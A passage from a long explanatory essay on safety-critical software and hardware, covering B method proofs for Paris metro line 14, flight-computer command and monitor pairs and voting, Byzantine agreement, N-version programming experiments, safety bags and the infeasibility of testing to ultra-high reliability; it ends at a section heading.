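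MacKenzie also describes an older objection to program proof, made in 1979 by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use the result elsewhere. They did not expect anyone to give the long, tedious proof of a particular program the same scrutiny. Supporters of mechanical proof could answer that a machine would check every step, however tedious the proof. Darlington had neither a mechanical proof nor a community of mathematicians, but Taylor read the argument and tried to reproduce it, which answers much of the objection.

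A logician can accept a proof without knowing whether its specification is sensible, but a regulator has to decide whether to let a reactor run. Asmis, writing about Darlington and later approvals, says that regulators need evidence that software meets its requirements and does nothing unsafe, and that they rely heavily on testing, inspection, standard processes and qualified people. For them, a proof is one piece of evidence among several. VIPER's promoters could have avoided much of the dispute over it by stating which descriptions of the chip the proof connected and what it left unproved.

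### Météor: proving the design as it is written

The SACEM and Darlington teams had to prove software that already existed. For Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport, to write the train-protection software with the B method from the start. RATP also paid for the development of Atelier B, a set of tools for the method.

A B development starts with a mathematical description of what the software should do, including an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every state. Dehbonei and Mejia give one for a train:

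current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

For every operation, the tools then generate proof obligations, which require the developers to prove that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. Suppose a train is moving at 70 km/h under a limit of 80 with its emergency brake off, so the invariant holds. The train then receives a new limit of 60, and the operation that stores the limit changes nothing else. The train is now above its limit with the brake still off, so the invariant fails. A programmer could easily remember to check the brake when the speed changes but forget when the limit changes. In B, the developers could not prove the obligation for the operation that stores the limit until they corrected that operation.

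The developers next turn the description into a program through a series of refinements, and prove that each version agrees with the one before. Dehbonei and Mejia mention a set that becomes a list. For example, take a line with three track sections and a program that records which are occupied. At the abstract level, the operation for a train entering section s is

occupied := occupied ∪ {s}

which adds s to the set and has no effect if s is already there. Ordinary programming languages often have no sets, so the refinement uses a list with three slots. The developers also state how the two are related: the list contains exactly the members of the set, each of them once. The refined operation looks for s in the list, does nothing if it finds it, and otherwise puts s in the next free slot.

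The proof that this is correct has two cases. If s is already in the list, it is also in the set, so neither changes. If s is not in the list, the operation adds it to both. The list must have a free slot, because it can contain at most the other two sections, once each. If the operation did not look for s first, three reports of a train in section 1 would fill the list, leaving no room to record a train in section 2.

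After the last refinement, a tool translates the result into a conventional programming language, which was Ada for Météor. The B text came to more than 115,000 lines and produced 27,800 proof obligations, according to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026). The tools proved more than 90% of them automatically, and people proved 8.1%, or about 2,250. The developers did no unit testing (testing each small part separately) on the safety-critical software, but they did test the assembled software and the whole system.

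Line 14 opened in 1998, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its protection software had never needed modification. Good engineers and stable requirements might also partly explain this, since no version was written without proof for comparison. RATP's later work on other lines offers a better comparison, because it applied its own proof tools to software that suppliers had developed and validated separately. Bonvoisin says that every such exercise found unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proof reduced the validation workload by about 25%.

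### Beyond the source code

The speed invariant concerns current_speed, a number in the computer's memory. SACEM worked out a train's position from a device attached to its wheels. If the wheels lock and slide on a wet rail, the device can indicate that the train has stopped while it is still moving. The program can then satisfy every proof obligation and still let the train go too far. The coded processor would not help, because it would calculate correctly from the wrong measurement.

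Railway engineers now use a related method, Event-B, to model the train, track and equipment together with the software. Ter Beek and colleagues describe its use on Alstom's Urbalis 400 train-control system. The original B proofs showed that the software matched its specification, but not that the specified algorithm would keep the trains safe. Engineers therefore built a model that related the real position of each train to the protected area the software calculated for it. A similar project for New York's Flushing Line revealed assumptions about how subsystems behaved, which engineers could then discuss with the people responsible for them.

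The data can also be wrong. A supplier may install the same proven program on several lines and give it a different description of the track for each. If that description misplaces a signal or a speed limit, the program will protect the wrong place. RATP uses a tool called OVADO to check such data against rules written in the B language. Timing also needs separate treatment, because the B method could not express SACEM's real-time constraints and the system's developers had to use simulation. In 2016, Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered but thought the safety of the whole system was far from mastered.

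Railways remain one of the main industrial users of formal methods in 2026. Urbalis 400, which was developed using B, runs on more than 100 lines. Ter Beek and colleagues also report that researchers often apply model checking to interlockings, which must enforce the same kind of rules as the mechanical lever frames. EN 50716, the European software standard that recently replaced EN 50128, still recommends formal methods and puts more weight on modelling in general.

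EN 50128 has not made proof universal. Ter Beek and colleagues describe formal methods as mandatory under the standard for software at the highest safety levels, but Bonvoisin says it highly recommended them and still permitted development based on testing. European competition rules prevented RATP from requiring B in its tenders, so it asked for B or a method with equivalent power of proof. Some suppliers chose other approaches.

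Cost is another obstacle, although the evidence is mixed. Siemens, which used B for New York's Canarsie Line, concluded that development cost less overall than it would have with conventional methods because fewer errors appeared late, but Siemens was the supplier and was judging its own project. Outside railways, the use of B to develop software has declined, and ter Beek and colleagues point to the shortage of experts and the cost of proving every obligation.

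## Flight computers that check themselves

A reactor protection system that finds a fault in its own electronics can drop the control rods, and a train can brake, but a flight-control computer has no similarly safe action to take. If it switches itself off in the air and nothing takes over, the pilots can no longer move the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. A monitor on an aircraft therefore has to find the faulty part, disconnect it and leave something else in control.

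This need grew with fly-by-wire, which replaces the cables and rods between the pilots and the control surfaces with wires and computers. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes how the demands changed at Airbus. On the A310, in the early 1980s, digital computers moved only the flaps, slats and spoilers. The crew could manage without these, so the computers could stop if necessary, but mistaken movements had to be extremely rare. On the A320, certified in 1988, every control surface depends on electrical commands. Computers that switched off at the slightest doubt would prevent wrong commands, but they could leave the aircraft without any commands.

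Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains one way to derive aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. To expect none in the life of the fleet, designers must make each one rarer than about once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours. The regulations also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

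No single computer is that reliable. If each computer fails once every 10,000 hours on average and failures are unrelated, the chance that two particular computers both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸, and for three it is 10⁻¹². Several computers together can therefore meet the target, as long as the system detects when one has failed.

### Timers and pairs

The simplest check is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that the program must keep restarting. For example, a program might calculate new commands every 10 milliseconds and restart a 25-millisecond watchdog at the end of each pass. If the program gets stuck in a loop, the counter runs out, and the watchdog resets the processor or cuts off its outputs.

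A watchdog catches a processor that has stopped or is running far too slowly. It does not check the results, so a program that calculates an elevator angle of 20° instead of 2° will pass if it finishes on time. It can also miss a stuck program if the code restarts the watchdog's timer in the wrong place. For example, if a clock signal triggers the restart, the timer will keep restarting even when the main calculation hangs. Airbus's computers have watchdogs and also check that the program goes through its steps in the right order.

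To catch wrong results, engineers build a flight computer as a command and monitor pair: two lanes, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and program. Both lanes calculate what the control surface should do, but only the command lane drives it. If the results differ too much, either lane can open relays that disconnect the whole computer, and another computer takes over.

Comparing the two lanes catches almost any fault that changes the output of one lane, including faults nobody predicted. It does not show which lane is wrong, so the healthy lane goes out of use along with the faulty one. It also can't catch an error that both lanes share. If both receive the same false airspeed, or both programs follow the same mistaken requirement, their outputs will match even though both are wrong.

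The monitor lane can also fail unnoticed, like the shutdown valve that jams open. If the monitor lane can no longer open the relays, the fault has no effect until the command lane fails too. Briere and colleagues say that Airbus's computers typically test themselves whenever the aircraft's power comes on, which is at least once a day.

### How far apart, and for how long

Two healthy lanes rarely produce exactly the same number, because their sensors differ slightly and the lanes may read them at different moments. Designers therefore choose a threshold, which is the largest difference they will accept, and a persistence time, which is how long a larger difference must last before the computer disconnects.

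Suppose the pilot can change the commanded elevator angle by up to 30° per second, and the lanes read the stick up to 20 milliseconds apart. The timing difference alone can make their commands differ by 0.6°. Sensor errors can add another 0.4°, so healthy lanes can differ by 1.0°, and the designers set the threshold at 1.5°. Electrical interference can also corrupt a reading for up to 30 milliseconds, which is three passes of the program, so they require five bad comparisons in a row.

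If a fault makes the command lane's output run away at 40° per second, the difference is 1.2° after 30 milliseconds and 1.6° after 40. The first bad comparison therefore comes at 40 milliseconds and the fifth at 80, when the command is wrong by 3.2°. If the designers had required 50 bad comparisons, the error would have reached 21.2° before the computer disconnected.

The designers then have to show that the aircraft can withstand a brief error of 3.2° and a permanent error of just under 1.5°, which this monitor will never report. Briere and colleagues say that Airbus assesses undetectable errors by their effect on handling and on the loads on the structure. The errors the aircraft can withstand set the upper limit for the threshold and persistence time, and the normal differences between lanes set the lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the designers need better sensors,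 closer timing or a stronger aircraft.

A rule that requires five bad comparisons in a row can miss an intermittent fault. If a fault corrupts two passes out of every three, the count never exceeds two. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), a patent application by a Boeing engineer, instead uses a running score that rises with each bad comparison and falls with each good one. If a bad comparison adds 2, a good one subtracts 1, and the computer disconnects when the score exceeds 9, a steady fault still takes five passes to trigger disconnection. The intermittent fault produces the scores 2, 4, 3, 5, 7, 6, 8 and 10, so the computer disconnects on the eighth pass.

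Timing errors can defeat these calculations. Daniels reports in *A real-world Byzantine failure* that the primary flight computers on an Airbus A330 shut down because their command and monitor lanes had read different input values at slightly different moments. Less serious false alarms also cause problems. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that Airbus prefers continuous monitoring to occasional maintenance tests because fewer faults stay hidden, but that airlines suffer when a monitor reports too much.

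### Outvoting a faulty computer

With three computers, the system can identify a faulty one and keep operating. If two calculate 4° and the third calculates 9°, a majority vote gives 4° and identifies the third as faulty. Because the outputs of healthy computers seldom match exactly, designers often use the middle value instead. If at most one value is faulty, the middle value always lies within the range of the two good ones, because it is either one of them or a faulty value between them.

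*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) gives an example with three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If the aircraft is at 200 feet and one altimeter reads 500, the flight computers discard the 500 and use the middle reading. If one of the remaining two then fails and they disagree, the computers reject both because they cannot determine which is right.

Voting, like comparing a pair of computers, cannot detect an error that all the computers share, and two computers with the same fault will outvote a healthy one. Voting also assumes that all the computers start from the same inputs. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes how the Shuttle's computers detected and identified one that had failed. Goodloe and Pike's *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (2010) describes how this process went wrong before the launch of flight STS-124,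 when the computers did not start from the same inputs.

A diode failed in a unit that passed sensor data to four computers. Computer 4 received bad data, calculated a different result and was outvoted. Three seconds later, the same thing happened to computer 2. Computer 3 dropped out when engineers queried the faulty unit. The voting had removed working computers and left the faulty unit in place. Goodloe and Pike think the designers probably assumed that all four computers would always receive the same value from the unit because they were connected to it by shared wiring.

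### SIFT and the fourth computer

Researchers had worked out the theory of such faults about three decades earlier. In the 1970s, NASA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to design a computer reliable enough to fly an airliner and to prove that it worked. In the resulting design, SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), several processors ran copies of the same task. Ordinary software compared their results, ignored faulty processors and moved their work to other processors.

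Designers of railway relays had to know how each part could fail. SIFT's designers avoided this by treating every unit as either working or failed, with no assumption about how a failed unit would behave. As they wrote in *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, how a fault corrupted data therefore did not matter. But SIFT also had to tolerate a failed unit that sent different values to different processors, since the designers had not ruled this out.

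The SRI researchers Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport published the solution in 1980. They asked how many processors it takes to agree on a value if some are faulty. All the healthy processors must end up with the same value, and if the sender is healthy, it must be the value the sender sent. In a system of three processors, A, B and C, A reads a sensor and sends the reading to B and C, which then exchange the values they received.

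| Faulty processor | A sends to B | A sends to C | C tells B that A sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In both cases, B receives 10 from A and a report from C that A sent 20. When C is faulty, B has to use 10, because A is healthy and sent 10. B cannot tell the cases apart, so it also uses 10 when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C uses 20 when A is faulty, because as far as C can tell, B might be the faulty one. B and C then disagree, although both are healthy. Further messages don't help, because the faulty processor can keep sending misleading messages.

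A fourth processor, D, solves the problem. A sends its reading to the other three, which relay what they received to one another, and each takes the majority of its three values. If A is healthy and D is faulty, B and C each have at least two correct copies. If A is faulty and sends 10, 20 and 10, the others relay these values correctly, so all three hold the same set and choose 10. If A sends three different values, all three find no majority and use a preset default.

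In general, agreement despite f arbitrary faults takes at least 3f + 1 processors, so tolerating two faults takes seven. The proof uses the fact that no method lets three computers agree despite one arbitrary fault. If some method worked with 3f processors, three computers could each simulate f of them. One faulty computer would then count as f faulty processors, which the method tolerates, so the three computers could agree despite the fault, contradicting the three-computer result.

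Lamport and his colleagues later called these faults Byzantine, after a story about generals who must agree on an attack when some are traitors. The limit assumes that a faulty processor can misreport what another one sent. If every message carries a signature that no other processor can forge, three processors are enough for one fault. Four computers are enough only if they exchange the inputs they received before they calculate, as well as comparing their results afterwards.

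SIFT remained a laboratory machine. Its developers used mechanical provers to relate increasingly detailed descriptions of the design, but their proof did not cover everything in the running system. Rushby and Friedrich von Henke later used a machine to check the published proof of a method for synchronizing SIFT's clocks. They found errors in the argument and repaired it.

### Five computers on the A320

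Airbus based its design on command and monitor pairs. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), each of which is such a pair. Any one of the five can keep the aircraft flying safely, and the system performs normally with one out of action. When the computer controlling a surface disconnects itself, another takes over almost instantly.

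Extra copies would be of little use if one mistake disabled them all, so the two types differ. Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the Motorola 68010 processor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around the Intel 80186. The command and monitor lanes also run different software, so the aircraft carries four programs where one would do the job. Airbus did not relax its development standards in return, and treated the differences as an additional precaution. (Researchers have tested by experiment how often separately written programs make the same mistake.)

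In-service failures suggest the precaution was worthwhile. Traverse and colleagues report that an A320 lost both ELACs when its air conditioning failed, because a batch of them contained a part that did not meet its temperature specification. On an A340, a fault in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers, the equivalent of the ELACs. The secondary computers, which were of a different type, remained available both times. These were hardware problems, so they provide little evidence about whether different software helps.

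The lanes within a computer have more in common than it may seem. On the A340, engineers drew the functions of the primary computers as diagrams, and a tool turned these into code, using one translator for the command lane and another for the monitor. An error in one translator should make the lanes disagree, but an error in the diagram will reach both.

The A320 can also fall back on simpler control laws. Normally, the computers use measurements of the aircraft's motion to calculate how to move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's commands. If too many sensors fail for cross-checking, the computers switch to direct law, in which each surface moves in proportion to the stick's movement. The SECs, the simpler type of computer, contain only direct laws, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust because they do less.

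If all the computers fail, the pilots can still use mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Airbus (2004) claimed no credit for this back-up in certification because it expected the need for it to be extremely improbable. Later designs replaced the mechanical links with electrical ones. According to *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), the A350 has three primary and three secondary computers, and a separate back-up module with its own hydraulically powered generator.

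### Nine lanes on the 777

Boeing relied on voting for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. The aircraft has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes, and four mainly analogue units that convert the computers' commands into signals for the actuators. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, says the design also triplicates the electrical and hydraulic power supplies and the communication paths.

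The 777's flight computers vote in two stages. Within each computer, three lanes calculate the commands, but only the master lane transmits them. If one lane produces a wrong result, the other two exclude it. The three computers then exchange their commands, and each sends out the middle value. If a faulty computer sends different values to the other two, the middle value each of them selects still falls within the range of the two good computers' values. This protects the control surfaces without the exact agreement that SIFT needed, but it would not work for a yes-or-no decision, which has no middle value.

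The three lanes in each computer use different processors and compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). A design flaw in one type of processor affects only one lane in each computer, and the other two outvote it. With only two lanes, the same flaw would shut the computer down. Boeing used the same source program for all the lanes, so the different compilers do not protect against a mistake in that program.

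The spare lanes also let airlines postpone repairs. The 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two lanes out of action, if they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out of action. Airbus added some of its redundancy for the same reason. Traverse and colleagues say that three computers would be enough for safe pitch control on the A340-600, and that the fourth lets the aircraft take off with one failed.

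The 777's flight controls have three modes. In normal mode, all functions work. In secondary mode, which the computers enter if, for example, they lose airspeed data, they still calculate commands but provide fewer functions. In direct mode, the actuator units bypass the flight computers and follow the pilots' controls. The pilots can select direct mode with a switch, even if none of the three computers has detected a fault. Two spoiler panels and a back-up control for the stabiliser remain mechanical.

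### Limits on the pilot

Fly-by-wire computers can also check the pilots' commands. Because these commands pass through the computers, the computers can alter any that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. This is runtime enforcement, with a trained human in place of the untrusted program.

An Airbus pilot uses the sidestick to request a load factor, which is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, rather than to set the elevator angle directly. Level flight is 1 g, and the A320's computers keep the load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g. They also keep the nose between 30° up and 15° down, and prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Airbus (2005) told pilots that with the stick fully over, the aircraft flies at the maximum safe limit.

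Airbus argues that this lets pilots act faster. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft can immediately pull the stick all the way back and concentrate on where to go, without worrying about stalling or overloading the wings.

Boeing chose to discourage pilots from leaving the flight envelope but still let them do so. If a pilot banks a 777 too steeply, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn, but the pilot can push through the resistance. Bartley calls this "protection" rather than "limiting" and says the idea is to inform the pilot and leave the decision to them. This design also fits Boeing's wider aim of making the 777 behave like the aircraft its pilots already knew.

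The case for Boeing's approach is that pilots may face emergencies the designers did not foresee. Airliner structures must withstand 1.5 times their limit load, so an aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain would accept a bent wing to avoid it. But the extra load factor is available only at high speed. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, so at 1.5 times its stalling speed in level flight an aircraft can reach only 1.5² = 2.25 g, and pulling harder makes it stall. Below about 1.6 times the stalling speed, the 2.5 g limit therefore does not restrict the pilot, and the stall protection helps a frightened pilot get the wing's maximum lift.

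Both manufacturers remove these protections when the computers lose the data they depend on. An Airbus with only one working set of air-data and motion sensors replaces them with warnings, and the 777 drops them in secondary mode. An aircraft cannot brake to a stop as a train would, so the computers return authority to the pilots. This works only if the computers recognise bad data. In 2008 the computers of a Qantas A330 failed to recognise false readings and pitched the nose down.

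## Independence: what a second channel is worth

A second flight computer on an Airbus, or a second shutdown system at Darlington, makes the whole much safer only if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. Each computer or shutdown system is a channel, a path from the sensors to the safe action that can work without the others.

Two channels are independent if no shared cause can make them fail together. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate probabilities:

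P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

A common-cause failure is one event or mistake that disables both channels. Even a rare one can make both channels fail together far more often than multiplying their separate failure probabilities would suggest. Suppose a chemical plant has two shutdown valves in the same feed pipe, and each is jammed 1% of the time. If the jams are unrelated, both valves are jammed 0.01% of the time. If one jam in ten comes from deposits in the liquid that block both valves at once, both are jammed at least 0.1% of the time, or at least ten times as often.

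Physical separation removes many of the causes of failure that hardware channels might share. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, think it reasonable to assume that computers fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding. Separation does not protect against programming mistakes. Software fails when an input triggers a fault already in the program, rather than by wearing out, so two copies of a program fail on exactly the same inputs. Engineers therefore need a second program that is different from the first.

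### Recovery blocks and N-version programming

A recovery block contains two or more routines for the same task and an acceptance test for their results. Suppose a program needs the square root of 2. It saves its state, runs the main routine and squares the answer. If the routine returns 1.5, the square is 2.25 and the test fails, so the program restores the saved state and runs the alternative routine. That routine returns 1.4142, whose square is within 0.0001 of 2, so the test passes and the program continues.

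The protection depends on how good the test is. Squaring a number is much easier than finding a square root, so the test is unlikely to contain a mistake, but few tasks have such a convenient check. A weaker test, such as whether the answer is positive, would have accepted 1.5.

N-version programming selects a result by majority vote instead of by a test. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and all N run on the same inputs. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), promoted the method from the late 1970s.

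Butler and Finelli calculate how reliable N-version programming would be if the programs failed independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on one run in a million. The majority vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same run, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours, compared with about once in 280 hours for a single program.

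With gains that large, the separate programs would not have to be very good. Avizienis suggested that combining versions might let developers spend less on checking each one. Someone even proposed buying versions from hobbyists by mail order.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Early evidence suggested that the programs might not fail independently. One review found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe. Knight and Leveson (1986) designed the first experiment to test the independence assumption, which they reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

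They gave one specification to students at two universities, in Virginia and California. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to allow the launch of a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. This produced 27 programs.

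Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust. They estimated that this was equivalent to about twenty years of use, because each input represented an unusual event. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. The average program failed on about 700.

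If the 27 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The figure of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes were ones that any programmer might make. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to take one of the points as a corner and measure the angle between the lines to the other two. The points lie on a line if the angle is 0° or if it is 180°, which happens when the chosen point lies between the others. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the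 231.

Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference. But the cosine of a very small angle is almost 1, so a program that compares numbers to six decimal places treats the cosines of 0 and 0.0005 radians as equal, even though it can distinguish the angles themselves.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as other students.

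### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that nobody had shown more testing removes shared faults in particular. A tester may overlook the same special case as the programmers.

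Another objection was that a six-page specification left too little room for the programs to differ. A later UCLA experiment used a 64-page specification. According to Knight and Leveson, it was longer because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, and this made the programs more alike.

The critics also said that their own experiment had given a different result, since very few of its faults were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a count of identical faults cannot show that the programs fail independently. They added that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had tested programs developed under a more disciplined process and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

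Knight and Leveson gave too little weight to an objection from Joseph, one of the former students. He argued that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failed programs make similar errors. If they give different wrong answers, the system can at least detect that something has gone wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but on the Gothenburg railway, signals turned red when the two programs disagreed. A system with a safe state stays safe even when its programs fail at the same time, as long as their wrong answers differ.

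Knight and Leveson claimed less than many people supposed. They said that their result might not extend to other applications and that N-version programming might still be useful. It was useful for their own programs, where a vote among three failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

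### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programs written in complete isolation from one another can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

They imagine a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of their programs that would fail on it. This fraction measures how difficult the input is. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with a probability equal to the average of θ. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so over all inputs:

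P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product of the programs' failure rates, which is the probability that they would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

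Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that every program gets them right, and 10% of programs fail on each of the others. A single program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in ten thousand overall, or a hundred times as many. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other is much more likely to fail too.

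A vote can even be less reliable than a single program. If 60% of programs would fail on a certain input, a single program gets it right 40% of the time, but a majority vote among three gets it right only about 35% of the time, and adding more programs lowers this further.

Human misunderstanding can make inputs difficult, as with the three points on a line, and so can the structure of the task. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs that raise an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition makes no difference when another is true, because the alarm is already on. It shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens at the same moments in every version.

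Suppose the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs, and two programs each get a different condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently. Each program's output is then wrong on 0.1% of inputs. If the output errors were also independent, both outputs would be wrong on one input in a million, but they are both wrong on 10% × 1% × 1%, or one in a hundred thousand. The launch interceptor program had many such conditions, and Bishop thinks it may have been close to the worst case.

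Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the same inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller later allowed for teams that use different methods and therefore find different inputs difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so two programs could fail together less often than independent ones. Bishop reports such a case from an experiment on reactor protection. Whenever a certain output was wrong, it was always 1 in one program and always 0 in another. Since the right answer is either 1 or 0, the two programs could never both get that output wrong at the same time.

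Measured gains from N-version programming vary widely. Bishop says that in the NASA experiment, a vote among three programs failed, on average, about a quarter as often as a single program. Figures that Knight and Leveson quoted earlier for the same programs imply a much larger gain. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter development and testing, a vote failed, on average, about one-thirteenth as often as a single program. Bishop concludes that the method works best when the programs are already likely to be free of faults.

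The specification is another shared cause of faults. In a German experiment on reactor software, it accounted for only 12 of the 104 faults, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual programmers' mistakes but few that came from the specification.

In 2008, Rushby wrote that methods such as N-version programming had "fallen into disfavor". Cost was part of the reason, since every version needs its own programmers. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made additional versions much cheaper, and that people have begun to experiment with the method again. These versions may not be independent, though. If the same model writes them all, its training is an obvious shared cause of failures, so developers would have to measure how often the versions fail together.

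### The safety bag

If the shared specification is a major source of common faults, it makes sense to write the second program from a different specification. A safety bag is one such program, which runs separately from the main program and checks each command before the machinery carries it out. Its developers work from a list of things that must not happen, which is much shorter than a full specification of the main program.

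The Austrian railway interlocking ELEKTRA uses this arrangement. One channel carries out the interlocking, and the other is a safety bag that checks the first channel's commands against safety rules. To let a train in from the branch at the small junction with five levers, the main channel has to check that the track is free, move the points, wait until they are in position, clear signal 4 and release the route after the train has passed. The safety bag needs only a few rules, such as "signal 4 may be clear only while the points are set for the branch".

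Suppose a mistake in the main channel causes it to clear signal 4 before the points have finished moving. The safety bag detects that the points are not in position and blocks the command, so the signal stays at stop. Two full versions of the main program might both have contained this mistake, especially if the specification listed the steps in the wrong order.

The safety bag checks only whether a command is safe. If the main channel never clears any signal, the safety bag has no unsafe command to reject, and the trains wait. The two channels may still share causes of failure. If a detector indicates that the points are in position when they are not, both channels will accept the command. The same happens if the safety rules are wrong, or if someone enters the wrong track layout for both channels.

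ELEKTRA handles design faults and hardware faults separately, according to Kantz and Koza's *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (1995). Its two different channels protect against design faults. To keep trains running after a hardware failure, it has three copies of its hardware and can bring a copy back into use while the system is operating. Alcatel Austria began development in 1985 and put the first system into operation in 1989. By 1995, about 15 were in use. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports that Alcatel delivered one in 2002 to control 188 sets of points at the Wels marshalling yard. Alcatel called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria.

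### How long a test would take

Six years of service on a railway sounds like strong evidence. To see how strong, suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 1% chance of completing it:

e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = 4.6 / λ

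For aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. With 10,000 units running day and night, the test would take about 52 years. These figures assume that no unit fails. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours, and if the developers corrected the fault, they would have to test the corrected program as a new one.

ELEKTRA's 15 installations cannot have had more than about 90 years (790,000 hours) of service between them by 1995. Even if none had failed dangerously, that record would show with 99% confidence only that dangerous failures happen less than about six times per million hours.

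Testing can take decades even if developers try to shorten it by extrapolating from how quickly the program improves as they correct it. Butler and Finelli try this extrapolation with published data on a program that at first failed on 98% of its inputs and, after five rounds of correction, on less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour after about 17 corrections. Finding the last fault would take about 42 years, even if the program processed only one input a minute in use and testers could run it a thousand times faster.

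Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by considering what an observer should believe. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at first and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, a system therefore has an even chance of completing another thousand without failure, unless there is other evidence in its favour.

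Adding a second program does not avoid this difficulty. Testers can show that each of two programs fails less than once in 100,000 hours, but multiplying the two rates to get a much lower one assumes that the programs fail independently. Showing that they do takes as long as testing for the lower rate directly. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. That joint rate is a thousand times the product of the two individual rates, but testers who ran the programs for 100 years would probably never see them fail together.

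Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can refute the claim that programs fail independently if the programs fail together often enough to observe, but they can't establish it for programs as reliable as aviation needs.

### A channel that may be perfect

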